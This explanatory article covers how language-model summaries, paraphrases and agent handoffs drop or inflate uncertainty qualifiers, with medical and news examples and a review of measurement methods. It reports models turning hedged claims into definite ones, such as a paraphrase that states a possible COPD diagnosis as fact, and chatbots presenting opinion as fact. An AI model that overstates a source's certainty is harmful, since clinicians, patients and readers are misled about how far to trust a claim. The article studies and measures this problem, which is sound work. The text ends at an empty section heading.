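# How uncertainty qualifiers survive or disappear in language model summaries and agent handoffs

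## What are uncertainty qualifiers, and how can they be lost?

An uncertainty qualifier is wording that limits how strongly or how widely a writer asserts a claim, such as "possibly", "the results suggest" or "in this sample". Doctors and scientists choose these words carefully because readers rely on them to judge how far to trust a claim and what to do about it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarise and reword much of this writing, and they often drop the qualifiers or replace them with stronger words. Qualifiers can also be lost when one AI program passes its findings to another.

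*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray report in which a radiologist noted more empty space than usual behind the patient's breastbone. The radiologist wrote that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, possibly explained it, but also had other diagnoses in mind. When Qwen3, a small language model from Alibaba, paraphrased the passage, it dropped "possibly" and gave COPD as the cause.

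A doctor who reads "possibly" still needs to order a test. The Global Initiative for Chronic Obstructive Lung Disease (GOLD, 2025), which publishes international guidance on the disease, advises that a chest X-ray cannot establish COPD, though it helps rule out other illnesses. A larger air space behind the breastbone is only one of the changes that may accompany the disease. Diagnosis requires spirometry, in which the patient inhales a drug that opens the airways, then blows into a machine as hard as possible. The doctor checks what share of the breath came out in the first second. GOLD's *Pocket Guide to COPD Diagnosis, Management, and Prevention* (2025) requires a share below 0.7 for the diagnosis.

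The word "possibly" gives a doctor reason to confirm COPD with spirometry, and one who reads instead that COPD is the cause may skip the test and prescribe an inhaler. That would breach the guidance, but many doctors already do so. According to *The Impact of an Electronic Health Record Intervention on Spirometry Completion*, only about a third of US patients with a new COPD diagnosis have the test. Fiore, Ricci and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, pooled studies of 23,765 people whose doctors had diagnosed COPD, and found that spirometry failed to confirm the disease in 42% of them. In the studies that tracked treatment, 57% of the wrongly diagnosed were receiving COPD therapy. Researchers have linked overuse of inhaled steroids to pneumonia and osteoporosis. These figures show the risks of acting without the test, but none of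 the diagnoses came from a language model, and Qwen3's paraphrase came from an experiment on archived reports.

### The kinds of qualifier

Most qualifiers are hedges, words or phrases that weaken the writer's commitment to a claim. The linguist George Lakoff introduced the idea in 1973. A radiologist can hedge the claim that a shadow on a scan is a tumour with a modal verb ("the shadow may be a tumour") or an adverb of probability ("it is probably a tumour"). A non-committal verb makes the claim weaker too. "The scan suggests a tumour" leaves room for another explanation, unlike "the scan confirms a tumour". The radiologist can also attribute the claim to someone else, who is then answerable for it ("according to the referring hospital, it is a tumour"), or state the limits of the evidence ("the image is blurred, and I cannot exclude a tumour").

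Scope qualifiers, such as "in this sample" or "most patients", limit whom or what a claim covers. They differ from hedges because a writer can be entirely sure of a claim with a narrow scope, but researchers do not always separate the two. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) lists "often" and "many students" as hedging language, alongside "might" and "probably". Boosters make a claim sound more certain. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly" among them.

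Whether a hedge survives can also depend on how formal it is. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) distinguishes formal from conversational hedges and finds that machine summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lose mainly the conversational ones. A summary can therefore omit signs of the speaker's hesitation even when it keeps the formal hedges.

Each qualifier applies to a particular claim. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) use "cue" for the hedging phrase and "target" for the medical claim it modifies. When a doctor writes that a blood clot in the lung "cannot be excluded", those three words are the cue and the clot is the target. Their scale of cues runs from "no", for a condition the patient certainly does not have, through "likely", "possible" and "unclear", to phrases such as "rule out pneumonia", for a condition the doctor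 only plans to check for. This last kind is fragile because removing "rule out" turns a plan to test for pneumonia into a diagnosis.

Counting hedge words before and after a rewrite does not reliably measure how much uncertainty was lost. Hedge words depend on context, as Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024) point out in *You Should Probably Read This*, and they do not always signal doubt. "You may go home" gives permission, and a doctor who tells a patient "I think you need surgery immediately" is probably not expressing doubt. When the doubt is real, its kind still varies. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) note in *From Delays to Densities* that hedges can mark the odds of a future event, a matter of opinion, or information open to more than one reading.

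### The ways to lose one

Here is an invented example: "In a trial of 60 nurses, the supplement may have shortened colds, but the trial had no placebo group." It has a hedge ("may have"), a scope qualifier ("of 60 nurses") and a stated limit of the evidence. Without a placebo group (people who took a dummy pill), nobody can tell whether the colds would have been just as short anyway. The table shows five ways a rewrite can lose some of this information, followed by the opposite error.

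| Change | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Deletion | In a trial of 60 nurses, the supplement shortened colds, but the trial had no placebo group. |
| Replacement by a stronger word | In a trial of 60 nurses, the supplement almost certainly shortened colds, but the trial had no placebo group. |
| Separation of the caveat from its claim | In a trial of 60 nurses, the supplement may have shortened colds. *(Two pages later:)* The trial had no placebo group. |
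| Removal of the whole claim | Researchers gave the supplement to 60 nurses in a trial with no placebo group. |
| Widening of scope | The supplement may shorten colds, but the trial had no placebo group. |
| Added doubt | In a trial of 60 nurses, there was some faint hint that the supplement might have shortened colds, but the trial had no placebo group. |

The simplest way to lose a qualifier is to delete it. In the collection that Belem and colleagues used, one radiologist wrote that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", and a model turned this into "The heart is a normal size." The model dropped "appears" and also "top", which meant that the heart was near the upper limit of normal.

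Replacement is harder to catch, because the new sentence may still contain a hedge. In another X-ray report, a cloudy patch "concerning for pneumonia" became one "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia". Changing a verb can also remove uncertainty. Participants in a study of alcohol advertising "perceived" that the advertisements broke an industry code, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote that they "identified" the advertisements as violating it. The new verb implies that the advertisements did break the code, which "perceived" leaves open.

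When a caveat is placed far from the claim it qualifies, a check that searches the full text will still find it, but a person who reads only the first page, or a program that copies only the first paragraph, gets the claim without the caveat.

Du and colleagues score the removal of a whole claim separately from the loss of its qualifier. They first check whether the target survives, and only then whether its cue does. Removing a claim doesn't directly give the reader a false belief, but it can change how the remaining claims read. The radiologist in the opening example considered COPD among several diagnoses. A summary that kept "possibly COPD" but left out the alternatives would preserve the hedge and still make COPD look like the leading candidate.

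Widening a claim's scope also leaves its hedge in place. In the table's example, "may" is still there, but a statement about what happened to 60 nurses in one trial has become a prediction about everyone. Human science writers exaggerate findings too.

Certainty inflation occurs when a rewrite expresses more certainty than its source. Certainty deflation is the opposite, and most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested inflate more often than they deflate. In one of their examples of deflation, researchers had written that higher crop yields were "shown to be" more effective at saving land when combined with other measures, and the model's version began "The results suggest". Too much doubt can hide a well-supported conclusion, as when a patient with a confirmed fracture reads that a fracture may be present.

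### Truth, expressed certainty and calibration

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. When someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence are true. Belem and colleagues treat both expressed certainty and calibration as separate from whether a claim is true.

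Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on 70 of them. That forecaster is well calibrated. Now suppose a phone app rewords the forecasts for its users.

- On Monday the app shows "70% chance of rain" and the day stays dry. The prediction of rain turned out false, but neither the forecaster nor the app made an error. Thirty of those hundred days should be dry.
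- On Tuesday the forecast is again 70%, the app shows "It will rain", and it rains. The claim is true and the forecaster's record is as good as before. Only the expressed certainty went wrong, because the app's wording was surer than the forecast behind it.
- On Wednesday the app switches to a second forecaster, whose "70%" days bring rain only 40 times in a hundred. The app copies the figure exactly, and it rains. The claim is true and the app changed nothing, yet the 70% was a poor guide.

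One slip like Tuesday's hardly affects calibration. But if the app showed "It will rain" on all hundred of the first forecaster's days, it would be wrong on 30 of them, so regularly overstating a well-calibrated source's confidence ruins calibration too.

The app owes its users faithfulness, which means agreement with the source rather than with the world. The two can conflict. Suppose it rains on 95% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. An app that changed the forecast to "almost certain" would be better calibrated than the forecaster but unfaithful to the forecast. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the users think they are reading. Someone who wants the radiologist's opinion presumably does not want a paraphrasing program to change it without notice, even if the change makes it more accurate.

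A text can also mislead in this way while keeping every fact. Qwen3's paraphrase mentions both the space behind the breastbone and COPD, as the report did, so a checker who went through it noun by noun would find nothing invented. COPD may even have been the right diagnosis. But the paraphrase changed COPD from one possible explanation for the finding to the explanation, and the doctor's next step depends on which it is.

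Standard similarity measures can miss the loss of a qualifier because the texts with and without it share nearly all their content. Du and colleagues had three models summarise and simplify clinical documents, with and without an instruction to preserve hedged statements. The instruction made the models keep noticeably more of the original uncertainty, but BERTScore, a common automatic measure of how closely two texts match in meaning, was around 82% in every condition. Patients may also miss the loss, since they usually cannot assess the evidence themselves and may take a definite-sounding sentence at face value.

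### Agents, handoffs and compaction

Much AI work now involves longer chains than one model rewriting one text for one reader. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using other models or tools such as web search. On a large job, one agent, called the orchestrator, may divide the work among other agents, called subagents, and combine the results they report back.

Suppose a pharmacy chain asks such a system whether to stock the cold supplement. The orchestrator assigns one subagent to look for trials and another to look for side effects. The first subagent finds the trial of 60 nurses and reports, "One trial: supplement shortens colds." This is a handoff, in which one agent or stage of work passes a result to the next, which relies on it. The orchestrator has not read the trial, so it has only the subagent's sentence to work from unless it goes back to check.

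*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a handoff transfers responsibility as well as information, because the receiving agent acts on what it gets. The paper also describes how uncertainty can be lost without any rewording. Suppose the subagent had to choose between two trials and the choice was nearly a tie. If it passes on only the name of the chosen trial, the orchestrator receives exactly what it would have received after an easy choice. Similarly, a subagent that correctly fills in a form with a box marked "effective: yes/no" has nowhere to put "possibly".

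Compaction is a handoff from an agent to itself. When a long job's record of searches, results and notes outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, the system replaces it with a shorter summary, and the agent continues from that. If the summary changes "may have shortened colds" to "shortens colds", the agent will work from the stronger claim unless it looks up the trial again.

An uncertainty carrier is anything that conveys uncertainty in a handoff. It can be a word such as "possibly", a number such as 70%, a structured field for confidence, or part of a model's internal state that the system passes directly to the next model.

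## How is a change in expressed certainty measured?

To measure a change in expressed certainty, researchers compare how certain the original and the rewrite sound. They have tried word lists, trained scoring models, marked-up texts and, most recently, language models that compare both versions side by side. All of these measure how certain the wording sounds, not whether the claim is true.

### Counting hedge words

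The simplest method is to count the hedges from a set list that appear before and after a rewrite. It is fast and repeatable, and researchers still use it. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), which uses AI auditors to look for patterns in other models' behaviour, includes an overconfidence check that returns 1 if a response contains no hedging markers and 0 if it contains any. A long, dogmatic answer with a single "perhaps" would score 0, the same as a careful one.

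Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, compared hedge counts with people's ratings of how certain each scientific finding sounded. The number of hedges only partly predicted the ratings, with a correlation of 0.55 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That figure probably overstates how well hedge counts work, because they had chosen their first thousand findings so that half contained a hedge. They also trained a simple model to predict certainty from hedge words alone. On findings it had not seen, the correlation between its predictions and the ratings was −0.02, because few of those findings contained any hedge.

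People often express doubt without using a hedge word. One finding in the collection read "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which contains nothing from the list. A longer list would catch more hedges but still miss some, because people hedge in so many ways. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) instead uses a language model to pick out the hedges, and the examples it gives the model include "1964 is what comes to mind" and "August 2011 sounds familiar".

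A plain count of hedges also gives "almost certainly" and "possibly" the same weight. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) avoids this by using a list that assigns each phrase a probability distribution over confidence levels, estimated by several language models. However, this method still can't handle phrases that aren't on the list.

### Scoring a whole sentence

Pei and Jurgens proposed training a model on human ratings instead. Their annotators had an hour of training and several practice rounds, then scored each finding on a six-point scale. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.63, or 0.57 on a random sample of findings.

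The same study labelled six things a finding can be certain or uncertain about: a number, the extent of something, a probability, a condition, the researchers' interpretation, and what people should do next. Uncertainty about a number ("approximately 250 individuals") barely lowered the overall certainty rating, while uncertainty about a probability ("possibly associated with") lowered it sharply. A single score for the sentence does not show which kind of uncertainty changed.

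For *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) collected 800 pairs of texts, each with a finding from a paper and the same finding in a news story or tweet. People rated the certainty of each text on a four-point scale, and a difference between the two ratings counted as a change. But raters often disagreed about the same text, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of the apparent changes must therefore come from noise in the ratings rather than from differences in the writing.

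Other researchers score "decisiveness", an idea from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the formula:

dec(A; R, Q) = Pr[A is true | R, Q]

Here Q is a question, R is the response and A is a claim in the response. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from the wording alone. In practice a language model estimates this probability, and researchers check its scores against surveys of the probabilities people attach to phrases such as "likely". They have to repeat the check when they change models. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) validated new models because Google was retiring the one that earlier work had used.

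*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* describes a small trained model that turns a hedged sentence into a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its root-mean-square error against human ratings was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly and about 17 with a decisiveness prompt. The small model also took about a second to do scoring that took GPT-5 more than ten minutes. However, the researchers had kept only 12,762 of 50,000 human ratings, after discarding those far from the average of their most reliable raters. The model is therefore good at predicting a consensus after most of the disagreement has been removed.

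All these scorers rate one text at a time, so a change in certainty is the difference between two scores. Belem and colleagues found that this works badly for detecting added certainty. They had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make small edits to scientific findings to produce more certain and less certain versions. They then applied a scorer trained on Wührl's data, for which a change could range from −2 to 2. The median change was −1.03 for the versions with added doubt, but only 0.04 for the versions with added certainty.

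The scorer rated hedged sentences so close to its maximum that it could not score more certain ones much higher. A classifier from Pei and Jurgens had the same problem. It gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the importance of a disease process, and 0.999 to one saying that the findings "strongly support" it. A scorer like this will detect when a model adds doubt but miss many of the cases in which a model removes it.

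### Tracing each expression into the summary

A sentence score also cannot show which of several uncertain expressions a summary kept. In *Aligning Uncertainty*, Kolagar and Zarcone (2024) tried to trace each expression. GPT-4 summarised 150 articles from an education website and a self-help blog, then tagged each uncertain expression in the articles and summaries as one of five types. "It may be raining" is epistemic, while "He believes that the Earth is flat" is doxastic, meaning it reports a belief. The other types cover conditions ("if it rains"), things under investigation, and obligations or changing circumstances.

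For each tagged passage in a summary, a program found the passage of the article closest in meaning and checked whether the types matched. This gave two scores:

- Precision = matching tags in the summaries ÷ all tags in the summaries = 426 ÷ 632 = 0.67
- Recall = matching tags in the summaries ÷ all tags in the corresponding article passages = 426 ÷ 865 = 0.49

About a third of the uncertain expressions in the summaries did not count as matching the source. But a match requires only the same type of uncertainty, not the same strength. "May" and "probably" are both epistemic, so a summary that changed "may help" to "will probably help" would still count as a match. The scoring can also be too harsh. If the article passage contains uncertain expressions of different types, the summary gets no credit, even when it reproduces one of them exactly.

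Two linguists reviewed GPT-4's tags on 15 articles and put their accuracy at 58.8%. After receiving their corrections, GPT-4 reached 100% on the same articles, but only 80.4% on two articles that the linguists had not corrected.

### Matching each cue to its claim

Du and colleagues measure whether a hedge is present and how strong it is, and they link each hedge to the medical claim it modifies. Their benchmark has 1,200 clinical documents, 200 of each of six kinds, including radiology findings, discharge diagnoses and pathology reports. They extracted 9,184 hedge-claim pairs from these documents and sorted them into five levels of strength.

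| Level | Example of a cue | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear" | 467 |
| Not asserted, only something to check | "rule out" | 706 |

The researchers extracted the pairs with fixed rules rather than a language model, so that no model would help write the answers for a test of models. Two of the researchers, who had medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs and judged 82% correct, with an inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.61. The sorting has some inconsistencies. For instance, the main text lists "suspicious for" as a cue for a probable condition, but the appendix lists it under possible conditions.

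Three models then summarised each document for the next clinician or rewrote it for a patient. Five rates describe the outcome, and the right-hand column gives them for Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries, which it wrote without being told to preserve hedges.

| Rate | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target retained | targets that appear in the output ÷ all targets in the source | 55.25% |
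| Uncertainty retained | retained targets at their original level ÷ all retained targets | 43.32% |
| Certainty asserted | retained targets that lost their cue and became definite ÷ all retained targets | 41.90% |
| Partial shift | retained targets that moved towards certainty but kept some doubt ÷ all retained targets | 5.30% |
| Over-hedging | retained targets that gained doubt ÷ all retained targets | 1.73% |

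Only the target rate covers everything in the source. The other four cover the claims that survived, so a reader who sees "43% retained" could easily think that 43% of the source's qualified claims came through intact. To get that figure, multiply the first two rates: 0.5525 × 0.4332 ≈ 0.24. Out of 1,000 qualified claims, the summaries would mention about 550 and keep the original level for about 240. Almost as many, about 230, would appear as definite statements. (The last four rates add up to only 92%, and the paper does not explain the remainder.)

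Some of the missing 76% are legitimate omissions, since a summary has to leave things out. The 24% also doesn't measure hedges alone, because more than a third of the pairs in the source are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", which express no doubt. About 2,200 pairs came through intact and the source has 3,233 negations, so in principle every surviving pair could be a negation, with no hedge surviving. If none were negations, about 37% of the other claims would have survived. Both extremes are unlikely, but the paper has no breakdown by level, and the overall score alone cannot narrow the range.

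Negations could also distort the score. The list of cues for absence includes "no", "denies" and "free of", but omits "not". The paper does not explain how the level of a claim in the model's output is determined. If the same list is used, a patient-friendly sentence such as "You do not have pneumonia" would contain no recognised cue and could count as a definite claim that the patient has pneumonia.

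The design also limits how much over-hedging the benchmark can detect. Every claim in it already has a cue, so if a doctor writes "The patient has a fracture" and the model changes it to "The patient may have a fracture", no pair records the change. The very low over-hedging rate therefore doesn't show that models rarely add doubt to definite statements.

### Asking which text sounds more certain

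Belem and colleagues start from an ideal score c, between 0 and 1, for how certain a text sounds. The change made by a rewrite is then:

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means inflation and a negative one deflation. Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of pairs in which the level changed at all, and it splits by direction:

- CD = pairs with δ ≠ 0 ÷ all pairs
- CD↑ = pairs with δ > 0 ÷ all pairs
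- CD↓ = pairs with δ < 0 ÷ all pairs

If 30 out of 100 rewrites sound surer than their sources and 15 sound less sure, CD is 45%, CD↑ is 30% and CD↓ is 15%. The ratio of inflation to deflation is 2. CD measures how common changes are, regardless of their size, so a slight shift in tone counts as much as the loss of "possibly".

The study uses GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge which of the two texts presents its main finding more confidently, rather than calculating c. The model can answer that one text is clearly or slightly more confident, or that there is no clear difference. The study labels the texts only "Text A" and "Text B", so the model isn't told which is the original. It must explain its reasoning before it answers.

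Because language models can favour a text because of its position, the judge compares every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker one counts. If they contradict each other, the pair counts as a tie. The answers contradicted each other for 7% to 18% of pairs in the scientific tasks, depending on the task and the model that wrote the text. The researchers gave these pairs to a stronger model, GPT-5.1, which called half of them ties and could not settle another third.

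Reading the texts together seems to help. When a smaller model scored the deliberately edited findings one at a time, it often gave both versions the same score. Du and colleagues found a similar effect in a separate test where Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted cues into the five levels. Its score for recognising "possible" rose from 67 to 76 out of 100 when it processed several snippets together.

Other researchers give the judge a checklist. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) uses six questions about certainty, such as whether a summary presents a speculative idea as an established fact. Four of the six cover only inflated certainty, so needless doubt added by a summary would mostly go undetected. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) includes a label for summaries that keep a claim but weaken it. A comparison in which either text can be rated as more certain can detect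 both errors.

The tests on single sentences use 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased the findings or rewrote them in the style of *The New York Times*, and paraphrased the X-ray sentences or simplified them for patients. The researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences for expressing uncertainty. Most sentences in such reports sound fairly certain, so the rates do not show how often a model would distort an ordinary report.

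### How far to trust the judge

To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues asked people to make the same comparisons on 240 pairs. They recruited 138 US adults with university degrees and excluded nine who failed quality checks. Each person compared 20 pairs, so each pair had about ten ratings. Agreement among participants was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, even though they had to match the majority answer on at least four of five practice questions to take part.

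The researchers then measured how well each person's answers matched the average of everyone else's. The correlation (Kendall's tau, which compares rankings) was 0.34 for the average person and 0.47 for the judge, GPT-5.4 mini. The judge is therefore better than a randomly chosen reader at predicting which of two texts most readers would find more certain. It also did better than the scorer trained on Wührl's data, by about 0.16.

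That is a low bar, though. One person's answers are noisy, which lowers their agreement with the group, so a judge could score higher just by being more consistent. At 0.47, it will still often differ from the consensus on a particular pair. It is better suited to estimating a rate across hundreds of rewrites than to deciding whether one medical summary is safe. Even then, averaging removes only random errors, so a larger sample will not correct any consistent bias in the judge.

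Ratings of certainty can still be useful when people agree poorly, because averaging smooths out much of the disagreement. By the standard formula for pooled ratings, the average of ten people's ratings has a reliability of roughly 0.77 when their agreement is 0.25. People also agree more when the change in certainty is large, because they differ over whether a tiny change counts. When three of the paper's authors labelled the deliberately edited findings, they agreed well on the versions with a real shift (a kappa of about 0.74) and poorly on the versions meant to be equally certain (0.22).

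CD counts even tiny changes in expressed certainty. Counting only pairs in which the judge called one text "clearly" more confident lowered the distortion rate in the news task from 44–75% to 4–16%. Both ranges describe the same rewrites, so any reported rate depends heavily on how large a change must be to count.

It also depends on the noise floor, the rate of change a measure reports when nothing has changed. The paper doesn't give this rate for the final judge, but its appendix describes a test in which an earlier version compared 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. It called 62 ties, gave inconsistent answers on 25 and reported a change in 13. On this evidence, a model that preserved certainty perfectly could still get a CD of about 13%.

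Reported CD rates can be roughly corrected for the judge's errors. The same judge detected 99 of 100 deliberate decreases and 91 of 100 deliberate increases, or 95% on average. If it performed that well on ordinary rewrites, a reported CD of 50% would mean that about 45% of texts had really changed, and a reported 20% would mean about 9%. The correction is therefore much larger for low rates than for high ones.

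These numbers are only a guide, because the earlier judge had three possible answers instead of five and no worked examples, and some of the "equal" pairs may not have been quite equal. Of its 13 apparent false alarms, nine were for increases in certainty and four were for decreases. The paper's main results also show more increases than decreases, and the judge might account for part of that difference, but 13 cases are too few to rule out chance.

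The human check also covered only scientific findings. The researchers did not compare the judge's verdicts on single X-ray sentences with those of radiologists or patients. As a partial safeguard, they rescored all the sentence-level results with the older trained scorer. The new scores showed less distortion overall but similar differences between tasks and between the scientific and medical texts.

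Whole documents are even harder to compare because a summary can merge or drop claims. The judge must first find the claims that both versions share, then compare the certainty of each. The researchers inspected its work on 160 edited sentences from X-ray reports, but they also used those sentences to improve its instructions, so this was not an independent test. They had no comparable set of edited texts for the 500 academic abstracts in the benchmark.

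## How faithful are model summaries in general?

Developers test a summary's overall faithfulness more often than its handling of certainty. They check whether it contradicts its source or adds anything to it, and call either fault a hallucination. In tests published since 2025, hallucination rates for well-known models ranged from about 3% to 21%, depending on the model, the texts and the method of checking. These rates are a poor guide to whether qualifiers survive, because a summary can change "may" to "is" while getting every name, number and event right.

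### Hallucination rates for named models

One widely used ranking comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. In November 2025 it launched a harder version of its test, with more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport. Each model must summarise every article in at most a fifth of the article's length, using only the information given and keeping the tone of the passage. Vectara's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count against a model, so Vectara also reports how often each one answered.

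Detectors like this also make mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's own work, acknowledges that trained detectors and language model judges both still struggle to identify hallucinations. It introduces FaithJudge, a language model judge whose instructions include examples of hallucinations that people have marked. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives FaithJudge's results for a dozen models, some of which appear in the table below.

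The two figures for March 2026 are less reliable. They come second-hand from an anonymous blog post, Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), and another website gives about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | Vectara's detector, November 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 | over 10% each | Vectara's detector, November 2025 |
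| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | Vectara's detector, November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% | Vectara's detector, March 2026 (unconfirmed) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | Vectara's detector, March 2026 (unconfirmed) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% | FaithJudge, 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% | FaithJudge, 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% | FaithJudge, 2025 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.7% | FaithJudge, 2025 |

Unfaithfulness rates from different tests are not comparable because the tests use different judges and texts. In Vectara's test, the more capable models did not do better. Gemini 3 Pro, which Vectara praises for its reasoning, failed about four times as often as the small and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. This may be because strong models draw more inferences, which the test forbids. A summary counts as unfaithful if it adds a fact that isn't in the article, even if the fact is correct.

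A rate per summary also looks worse than a rate per claim, because one unfaithful claim is enough to fail a whole summary. If each summary made ten claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being unfaithful, about 10% of summaries would fail (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). This may partly explain why Vectara found higher rates for longer articles, which allow longer summaries.

### Answers about the news

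Chatbots also summarise the news when they search the web and combine the results into an answer. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how well they do this in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Who is the Pope?" With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

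They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Some cited pages that did not support the claim, and others cited nothing. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%. An answer could fail for lacking a link even if everything in it was right, so the 45% is not a hallucination rate like Vectara's.

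The journalists also checked for opinion presented as fact, and found significant issues of this kind in 6% of answers. For example, Copilot stated that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. Naming the speaker is one way to hedge a claim, so this figure measures the loss of one kind of qualifier. However, the share ranged from 1% to 17% across broadcasters, and some of that variation may reflect how strictly their journalists judged.

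Other lost qualifiers were counted in other categories. After an earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini reported only that the toll "could exceed 10,000", which is still hedged but omits the probability. In a study of extreme weather in 2024, researchers recorded 219 events but had enough information to study only 29 in detail, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 events analysed. Dropping the scope qualifier turned 25 out of 29 (86%) into 25 out of 219 (11%), which made the effect of climate change look much weaker.

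The study discusses both examples under missing context. It also has a chapter on overconfidence, and the accompanying EBU and BBC toolkit lists "over-confident tone" as a fault. However, the journalists did not score overconfidence, so the study gives no rate for it.

The BBC's results show signs of improvement since a similar test it ran six months earlier. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and opinion presented as fact fell from 12% to 3%. The EBU and BBC do not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the 2025 results that July.

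Other organisations did test chatbots in 2026, with very different results:

- In May, the start-up Forum AI reported factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. It graded them with its own AI model, as The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* notes.
- In October, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of answers to US voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes the test, which covered seven AI products.

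The two tests used different questions, products and graders, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots improved over the summer. Both also checked whether answers were true, not whether they were faithful to their sources. For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline may have copied it correctly from an outdated website.

In a third test, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually correct, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. But Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right or out of date. Readers therefore could not tell from the tone which answers to check.

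### How an automatic check works

Having journalists read thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so most developers use software. Many automatic checks rely on entailment. A source entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source is true. A typical check has four steps:

1. Split the summary into claims, usually single sentences or shorter statements.
2. Pair each claim with the source, or with the passages most likely to support it.
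3. Use an entailment model, trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled, to score from 0 to 1 how well the source supports each claim.
4. Combine the scores, for instance by averaging them, and fail the summary if the result falls below a threshold such as 0.5.

Suppose a summary changes a source's sentence "The supplement may shorten colds" to "The supplement shortens colds". The source does not entail the summary's claim, because it leaves open that the supplement does nothing. A perfect check would give the claim a low score.

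A real entailment model may miss the difference between the two sentences, which is only one short word and a verb ending. A model that relies on shared words will score the claim highly. Even if the model gives the claim a low score, averaging can hide it. If this claim scores 0.3 and the summary's four other claims each score 0.95, the average is (4 × 0.95 + 0.3) ÷ 5 = 0.82, and the summary passes easily. Using the lowest score instead of the average would avoid this, but only if the model had scored the claim low.

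Checks that use questions instead of entailment can miss the change too. They generate questions from the summary and compare the answers found in the summary and the source. The answer to "What does the supplement shorten?" is "colds" in both. Only a question about how sure the researchers were would expose the difference.

Even perfect entailment checking would catch only some of the ways a summary can lose or distort a qualifier. It would miss added doubt, because a source that establishes that a supplement shortens colds also supports the weaker claim that it may. It would also miss the omission of a warning that the trial had no placebo group, because the source would still support every remaining sentence.

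### What the checks respond to

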